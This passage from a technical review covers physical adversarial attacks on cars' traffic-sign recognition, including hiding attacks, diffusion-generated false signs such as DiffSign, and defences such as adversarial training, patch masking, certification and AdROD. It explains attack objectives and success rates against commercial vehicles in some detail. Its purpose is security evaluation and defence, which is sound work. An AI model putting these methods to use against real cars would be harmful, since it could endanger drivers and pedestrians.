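| 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Memorisation makes a hiding attack harder on a given car, but something else must explain the differences between cars. Car 2, which has a lasting memory, was the only car that any attack fooled, while Car 1 resisted every attack without one.

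The scoring may partly explain the result for car 1. A hiding attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign at any time before passing it, so a single detection could make the attack fail even if the car had no lasting memory of the sign. Poor transfer is another likely cause. The attacks had an average frame-level success rate of only 39% on six research detectors for which Wang and colleagues had not computed them.

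SysHA for those six detectors averaged 12.6%. Wang and colleagues note that this is close to the low success rate on the cars and treat it as support for their explanation. The similarity is weak evidence, however, because they calculated SysHA for 25 to 35 mph and the cars drove at 5 mph. At 5 mph, a 30 m approach contains more than 13 one-second stretches instead of about two, and SysHA for the RP2 rates in the worked example drops from 15% to roughly 1 in 80,000.

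Because of the slow speed, the test may also understate the risk on a normal road, but the speed makes the two successes more striking. By the formula, an attack needs an average success rate of about 93% in each of 13 stretches to have even a 37% chance of hiding a sign over all of them, so the patterns that worked must have fooled car 2 almost continuously.

Wang and colleagues can only guess why this car was so vulnerable. Its manufacturer may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or the car may use an older model, since new designs take years to reach production.

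The tests did not include misclassification attacks. For these attacks, the effect of memory depends on what the car does when it later reads the same sign differently. If it keeps the first reading, the attack has to work while the car is still far from the sign. If a later reading replaces the first, the last reading before the car passes the sign determines which speed limit the driver sees.

### False signs from image generators

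The formulas suggest that an attacker would do better to create a false sign than to hide a real one. The strongest evidence on commercial cars comes from work with text-to-image diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a written description.

Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, prompted diffusion models to generate stop signs without the features people rely on, such as the red colour, the octagonal shape or the word "STOP". They did not compute gradients or target a particular detector, but five detectors trained on COCO still often detected stop signs in the images. For one generator, the average detection rate was 88% when the prompt changed only the text, and 32% when it changed the shape, colour, text and pattern together.

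In a survey of 82 people, respondents identified the images with altered text as stop signs in only 7% of their answers. They were strict, though, and recognised photographs of real stop signs only 65% of the time. Sato and colleagues suggest that the generators reproduce subtle features that detectors use and people don't notice. A classifier trained to rely less on such features recognised 61% of the images with all four changes instead of 78%, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

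Sato and colleagues then printed 11 images, chosen partly for their high scores on research detectors, and held them in front of a production car's cameras. The car displayed a stop sign for 8 of them. They caution that the prints worked less reliably when the distance changed and may not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car. *MAGIC* (2024) is a later attack motivated by practical problems its developers had when they tried to use such images in the real world.

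DiffSign, the attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, adds a search to the image generator. Instead of accepting whatever the generator produces, the program adjusts the generator's starting noise and one of its text inputs to minimise

L = L_s + λ · L_d

The detection loss L_d makes the detector report the false sign. It averages the following term over the k boxes that best fit the picture:

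max(0, T − cᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in the target sign for box i, and T is the detector's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a box at 0.2 adds 0.09 to the sum, and a box at 0.6 adds nothing. The search therefore stops working to raise a box's confidence once it is high enough for the detector to report the box.

The similarity loss L_s keeps the picture from turning into an ordinary sign. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers so that a picture and a matching description get similar lists. The program removes the name of the target sign from the description, leaving only the disguise, such as an animal or a robot. L_s falls as the picture becomes more like the disguise. Without L_s, the attack was slightly more successful in digital tests, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP".

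The program also crops the image to the main object, because the detector might otherwise mistake something in the background for the sign. It then pastes the crop into street scenes from simulated viewpoints. For signs that the generator reproduces poorly, such as Chinese speed limits, the program can start from a picture of the real sign instead of random noise. This raised the success rate in digital tests from 14.6% to 82.5%.

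On the research detector used to compute them, the printed patterns worked in 83.3% of frames across different distances, angles and light levels. The success rate for the false stop sign fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night.

The developers then tested DiffSign on two commercial cars from leading brands that they don't name. One test used a false 5 km/h limit and another a false "children crossing" sign. They placed the prints either straight ahead or to the side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false signs on 97% of runs.

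This is much stronger evidence than a single demonstration, but the paper gives no separate results for each car, sign or position. The team also reports no control drives past similar pictures without a computed pattern. This control matters most for patterns that start from a real sign, because they may keep its outline and colours. In digital tests, leaving out the detection loss cut the success rate to below 1%, so the effect on the research detector did depend on the search. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took DiffSign's images for the real sign, compared with 90% for ordinary signs.

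### Are appearing attacks really easier?

The results on cars fit the prediction. Hiding attacks succeeded in 2 of 30 combinations, while DiffSign succeeded in 97% of runs and Sato and colleagues' images in 8 of 11 cases. But the tests differed in almost every respect, including the cars, the signs and how the patterns were made. DiffSign also transfers unusually well. Its false stop sign fooled six other detectors in 64% to 100% of frames, so it would probably work well even on a car with no memory.

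The two attacks by Zhao and colleagues allow a closer comparison, though only on research detectors. With full access to the detector, their hiding attack had about three times the frame-level success rate of their appearing attack. Over a whole drive, the order reverses, and the hiding attack scores 45.1% (SysHA) while the appearing attack scores 87.6% (SysAA). For transfer attacks, the scores are 12.4% and 64.2%. These whole-drive scores are calculated, using the same assumptions about memory and independence as before. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to try hiding and appearing attacks made by the same method on the same cars.

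Making a car display a false sign is also a weaker effect than making it react to one. The older appearing attacks failed in DiffSign's closed-loop simulations because the detector recognised their patterns only at short range. A single late detection may be enough for a car to store the sign and display it, but it leaves little time to brake. An appearing attack meant to stop a car therefore still has to work at longer range.

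### Newer recognition models

Research from 2026 has extended physical tests to newer models, but these two examples tested classifiers, not commercial cars. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* reports high success rates for its infrared display on 12 models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes small classifiers that learn from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. With RP2 stickers on a real speed limit sign, four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the versions trained with the new method did so in 12. The 16 cases cover only four distances, all under 5 m, and the attacker computed the stickers on other models.

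Neither result shows how attacks would affect a car that uses a vision-language model to interpret the road, or a single end-to-end network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking. Such a car might have no separate sign detector and no list of remembered signs. SysHA and SysAA would then not apply, and testers would have to judge an attack by how the car drives.

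## Which defences reduce the risk, and how far?

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests of a defence on a printed sign filmed from a moving vehicle. At 20 km/h, a patch on a stop sign fooled an undefended YOLO detector in 76% of frames and the defended one in 31%. Researchers have tried most other defences only on digital images. Several of those failed against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and computes the pattern to get past it.

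### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the model throughout its training. At each step, the program computes a change δ that raises the loss on the current images, then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered ones:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum is over all permitted changes δ

A detector's loss has a classification part and a box part, which complicates defence. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the gradients of the two parts on the same image. An attack on either part also damaged the other because both share a backbone, but the gradients differed in size and often pointed in different directions.

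Suppose an image has three pixel values. The gradient of the classification loss is (3, −1, 1) and the gradient of the box loss is (−2, 2, 1). The table shows the effect of moving each value by one unit, as FGSM does.

| Loss attacked | Change to the pixels | Change in classification loss | Change in box loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | (+1, −1, +1) | +5 | −3 |
| Box | (−1, +1, +1) | −3 | +5 |
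| Sum of the two | (+1, +1, +1) | +3 | +1 |

Attacking both parts of the loss together raises the total loss the most, but training a detector only on such images leaves out the strongest attack on either part. Zhang and Wang therefore compute a separate attack on each part for every training image and keep the one that gives the higher total loss. They tested this on an SSD model and Pascal VOC images, changing each pixel value by up to 8 units. The table gives the mAP in per cent.

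| Training | Clean images | Attack on classes | Attack on boxes | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Adversarial, sum of the losses | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Adversarial, stronger of two single attacks | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

The detector scored 28 to 38 points higher under attack but 24 points lower on clean images, which is a serious drawback for a car that rarely or never meets an attacker.

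The choice between the two attacks may matter less than it appears from these figures. In their 2023 work on backbones, Li and colleagues retrained Faster R-CNN both ways and attacked it with smaller, more careful steps. Under an attack on the classes, the detector scored 18.2% with Zhang and Wang's rule and 19.0% with the plain sum. But *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that attacking the sum worked no better than attacking the classification loss alone, and it also keeps one of two attacks per image. The gradients clearly conflict, but it is uncertain whether treating them separately helps.

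The same retest broke RobustDet, a defence that *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) presents as a way to keep more accuracy on clean images. The detector adapts its weights according to a small network's estimate of whether an image has been attacked. The published score under an attack on classification was 41.5%. Li and colleagues changed only the step size of the attack, and the score fell to 0.7%, below the 1.3% of an undefended SSD. Several small steps were enough to evade the small network. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* still ranks RobustDet ahead of adversarial training based on its original scores.

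### Hardened backbones and training with patches

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and detection datasets are small. Li and colleagues therefore started with a backbone that other researchers had trained on attacked images from ImageNet, a much larger image classification dataset. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, adjusting the backbone ten times more slowly than the rest so that it kept its robustness.

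The result was the hardened Faster R-CNN from the earlier comparison of attacks on classes and boxes. It scores 69.7% on clean images and 32.2% under an attack on the classes, compared with 58.5% and 19.0% for adversarial training with an ordinary backbone. On clean images, it still scores about 11 points less than an undefended detector. On COCO, replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with the newer ConvNeXt-T raised the score from 49.3% to 55.4% on clean images and from 25.5% to 32.4% under attack.

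Detection improved much less for the smallest objects, which include distant road signs. With a ResNet-50 backbone, their average precision over stricter IoU thresholds was only 5% to 6% under attack, compared with 12% to 16% on clean images.

These attacks make faint changes to every pixel, whereas a sticker makes strong changes to a small area. *PBCAT*, from 2025, trains detectors on both. It places a patch at a random position on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that affect the loss most. It then adds faint noise to the entire image. The table shows Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people when the attacker has full access to the defended model.

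| Training | Clean images | Patch by Thys and colleagues | Clothing with an adversarial texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% |
| Faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% |
| *PBCAT* | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% |

Training with square patches but no noise did little to protect the detector, which scored 35.4% and 1.6% under the two attacks, about the same as an undefended one. The only physical tests were four videos of people in printed clothing, with no road signs. The hardened detector found the people in most frames.

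Wu and colleagues trained a YOLO model on stop signs with patches, which reduced the success rate of RP2 stickers from 70% to 15% in digital tests. The mAP on clean images fell only from 56.2% to 53.9%. But patches on people still fooled this model in 65% to 68% of images, about as often as they fooled an undefended one (59% to 69%). A carmaker would have to include every important type of object in this training, and an attacker could still look for a type of pattern that the carmaker left out.

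### Finding the patch and blacking it out

Segment and Complete leaves the detector unchanged and cleans the image first. It works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network estimates, for each pixel, the probability that it belongs to a patch, and marks the pixels above 50%.
2. The program compares the marked area with squares of several sizes at every position in the image.
3. It selects every square that differs from the marked area by no more than a share γ of the square's own pixels.
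4. It blacks out all the selected squares and runs the detector on the result.

The middle two steps, called shape completion, come with a limited guarantee. If the patch is a square of one of the listed sizes and the network marks it with an error of at most γ, the program covers the whole patch. For example, if the patch is 100 pixels square and γ is 0.2, the network can get 2,000 of the 10,000 pixels wrong without leaving any of the patch visible. This tolerance also widens the black area. Even if the network marks the patch perfectly, a square shifted 10 pixels sideways differs from it by exactly 2,000 pixels, so the program blacks out that square too. In practice, the program starts with a small γ and raises it until at least one square is close enough to the area the network marked. If none is close enough at a set maximum γ, the program treats the image as having no patch.

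Liu and colleagues trained the network on 55,000 attacked images and then on patches computed to fool the network itself. The defence left the mAP of Faster R-CNN unchanged on clean COCO images. Patches of 100 by 100 pixels cut the undefended detector's mAP from 49% to 14%, but with the defence it was 45.0%, and 44.0% under an adaptive attack. Much of this resistance came from the second round of training. Without that round and shape completion, mAP under adaptive attack was 18.7%. With JPEG compression as the defence, mAP was 37.2% when the attacker ignored the compression and 18.0% when the attacker took it into account.

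They also tried the defence on 138 photographs of printed patches meant to make a detector report an object that was not there. The number of photographs in which the attack succeeded fell from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). The patches had rarely worked even without the defence, and the network had trained on other photographs from the same collection.

Segment and Complete did not protect stop signs in Wu and colleagues' digital tests. Four attacks succeeded in 70.1%, 85.1%, 72.8% and 37.5% of images, the same rates as without the defence, so the network probably failed to mark those patches. It worked far better on square, noisy patches like those in its training, where it cut the success rate of one attack on people from 59% to 12%. The tests in *PBCAT* show the same weakness, with an average precision below 1% against adversarial clothing. Even a correctly marked sticker is a problem on a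 sign, because the black square that covers the sticker also hides that part of the sign.

### Certified detection

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular result. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, obtained certificates by median smoothing. The program makes 2,000 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs a denoiser and the detector on every copy, and takes the median of each box coordinate. A small change to the image can shift the distribution of these coordinates only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has an L₂ size below ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original distribution:

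Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44 and the percentiles are the 7.5th and 92.5th.

Suppose the median box fits a stop sign exactly and is 100 pixels square. For each of its four edges, the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles lie 10 pixels on either side of the median. The worst case is a box with all four edges moved inwards. It is 80 pixels square, so its IoU with the sign is 6,400/10,000, or 0.64. This is above the usual threshold of 0.5, which certifies the position. The program also treats the class label as a coordinate, and certifies it only if both percentiles give the same label. (The real calculation uses slightly wider percentiles, because 2,000 copies only approximate the distribution.)

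The certificate gives almost no guarantee against stickers, because turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size √3, or 1.73, when pixel values run from 0 to 1, and that is nearly five times the limit. The defence also lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 on clean images from 48.7% to 31.9%, and it needed 2,000 runs of the detector for each image. The certified average precision was only 4.2%. The defended detector is probably more robust than the certificate implies, since a DAG attack within the limit lowered recall by just 1.1 points.

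*DetectorGuard* (2021) is one of two later methods that certify against patches. It uses an image classifier with proven resistance to patches to look for signs of an object anywhere in the image. If it finds signs that none of the detector's boxes explains, it raises an alarm, but it does not recover the missing object. It can certify only about 30% of the objects in Pascal VOC and 10% of those in COCO, even against a single patch that covers 1% of the image and lies far from the object.

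*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) gives that comparison and proposes a method that recovers the object. The program draws k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, first with one side blacked out and then with the other. It also runs the detector once on the full image, making 4k + 1 runs in total. Some of the masks remove a single patch completely, so the attacker has no influence on those runs.

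The program must then remove duplicates, which gives the attacker another opening. It drops a box found in a masked image if more than a share τ of that box lies within a box of the same class from the full image, and the attacker may have distorted the full-image box. The certificate allows for this. If g is the sign's true box and b is a box found with the patch removed, the final output always includes a box with the right label that covers at least this share of the sign:

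( τ · |b| − |part of b outside g| ) / |g|

If a patch covers the leftmost 25 pixels of a sign 100 pixels square, the program can cut along a line 30 pixels from the sign's left edge, removing the patch and keeping a strip of 70 by 100 pixels. If the detector finds a box that fits this strip and τ is 0.6, the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 7,000/10,000, or 42%. The program certifies the sign only if the share exceeds a chosen minimum for every position the patch could take.

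ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard, and performance on clean images dropped by about 1%. Its main guarantee covers hiding attacks that use one patch. It does not cover the two stickers by Eykholt and colleagues, because a mask large enough to remove both would usually remove most of the sign. The lines that define the masks can also miss distant signs. With 20 vertical lines across an image 1,280 pixels wide, the lines are 61 pixels apart, while a stop sign 30 m from the example camera is 25 pixels wide. If no line crosses the sign, every mask removes either all of it or none of it. Lines close enough to divide such a sign would require hundreds of detector runs per frame.

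Wu and colleagues found that the defence took 97 times as long to run as the plain detector. It reduced the success rate of RP2 stickers on stop signs only from 70% to 60%. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only the objects that pass the check.

### Checks across frames

Consistency checks look for contradictions caused by an attack. Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, run the detector on each video frame and on a copy with fewer colour levels. Ordinary detections usually survive this change, but an adversarial pattern may not. They measure how much the two sets of boxes differ, giving less weight to small boxes because these also fluctuate without an attack. The system raises an alarm only if the disagreement lasts longer than the tracker would keep a lost object, since the tracker can bridge shorter gaps.

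In digital tests on driving videos, the new measure of disagreement detected altered frames more accurately than mAP did in 27 of 30 comparisons. But giving small boxes less weight works better for cars and pedestrians than for distant signs.

AdROD combines a check across frames with random changes to the detector. The program uses random numbers to generate ten new versions of the detector for each frame. Each version also receives its own copy of the image, with the pixels in every 4-by-4 block rearranged in an order that version was trained to handle. The attacker cannot know the random numbers in advance, so one printed pattern has to fool many different detectors.

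Wu and colleagues offer two modes. AdROD-I runs all ten detectors on every frame and examines more closely the boxes on which they disagree. It takes 13 times as long as the plain detector and ran at only 5.4 frames per second on an embedded processor. AdROD-II runs the plain detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames, and only then starts the others. It adds 3% to the running time in normal use and averaged 13.9 frames per second under attack.

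The main outdoor test used a printed patch on a stop sign on a private road, approached from 20 m. The attack was SysAdv, which Wang, Luo and colleagues had designed around a car's braking distance. Against the undefended detector, the patch had no effect beyond 12 m, but it succeeded in 78% of frames between 8 and 12 m and in all frames between 4 and 8 m. The attack's average success rate was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II. Adversarial training on stop signs did about as well.

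The defence was less effective in the test at 20 km/h, where a wider lens made the sign look smaller. Two versions of the patch still succeeded in 22% and 31% of frames with AdROD-I and in about 34% with AdROD-II. In a closed-loop simulation, a car with AdROD-I never missed the stop sign at speeds up to 40 km/h, and one with AdROD-II missed it only rarely, at the highest speed.

The results against adaptive attackers are encouraging but not conclusive. In digital tests on AdROD-I, an attacker who knew everything except the random numbers raised the success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. But when this attacker computed the patch on ten generated detectors instead of two, the patch succeeded only 22% to 33% of the time even on the undefended detector, compared with 73% for an ordinary attack. The search was evidently not finding good patterns, and a better one might raise the success rate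 further.

### What other sensors and maps can add

A second sensor helps only if the attack doesn't affect it in the same way. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect a flat plate at the roadside where the camera reports no sign, though the plate might be an advertising board. It gives little information about the printed face, so it can't settle whether a speed limit is 40 or 60. Lidar could expose a sign projected onto a wall, because there is no separate plate, but it wouldn't expose a false sign printed on a board, because the board is a plate.

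A map works better against attacks that hide signs than against attacks that add false ones. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction, the car can warn the driver even when the camera doesn't detect it. A sign's absence from the map is much weaker evidence that the sign is false, because it may be new or temporary, such as a speed limit put up at roadworks that morning. A car that ignored all unlisted signs would resist false ones but would also miss the real limits at roadworks. The map may also list a permanent sign that workers have covered or removed.

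The four cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested displayed signs put up only for the test, so the cars evidently did not require a sign to be on the map. An attacker could exploit this with a false sign that could pass for a temporary one. The car could still compare the sign with the type of road, nearby speed limits and the behaviour of other traffic, but these clues can only make it more or less likely that the sign is real.

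### How realistic the tests were

| Defence | Most realistic test by its developers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Zhang and Wang | Digital images |
| Hardened backbones by Li and colleagues | Digital images |
| *PBCAT* | Videos of people in printed clothing |
| Segment and Complete | Photographs of printed patches, not on road signs |
| Median smoothing, DetectorGuard, ObjectSeeker | Digital images |
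| Check across frames by Li and Velipasalar | Digital driving videos |
| AdROD | Printed patches on a stop sign, filmed outdoors and from a moving vehicle |

Even AdROD's outdoor tests covered only hiding attacks. Wu and colleagues state that AdROD does not address false objects, which would require other checks, such as verifying that the object exists.

### Why false signs are harder to stop

In a car with spatial memorisation, a defence against hiding attacks only has to let the car detect the sign once, for long enough to store it. A defence against false signs has to work throughout the approach, because one lapse is enough for the car to store the false sign.

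If a defence cuts an attack's success rate to 50% in each of five stretches of a drive, the SysHA and SysAA formulas give a hiding attack a 3% chance of success over the whole drive and an appearing attack a 97% chance. The defence would have to cut the appearing attack's success rate to about 0.6% in each stretch to bring its overall chance down to 3%.

Some defences against attacks that hide signs may make false signs easier to create. ObjectSeeker adds boxes found in any of its masked images, and AdROD-I adds boxes that only some of its detectors report. Both rules help recover a hidden sign, but they also give a false sign more chances to appear in the output.

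A stricter memory rule reduces the risk from appearing attacks but increases the risk from hiding attacks. If the car in the example stored a sign only after detecting it in three of the five stretches, the appearing attack's chance of success would fall from 97% to 50%, but the hiding attack's would rise from 3% to 50%. The car could also delete a stored sign that it no longer detects at close range. That would remove some false signs, but the patch in Wu and colleagues' outdoor test would then cause the car to delete a real one. The undefended detector recognised that stop sign from 12 to 20 m away but lost it completely between 4 and 8 m.
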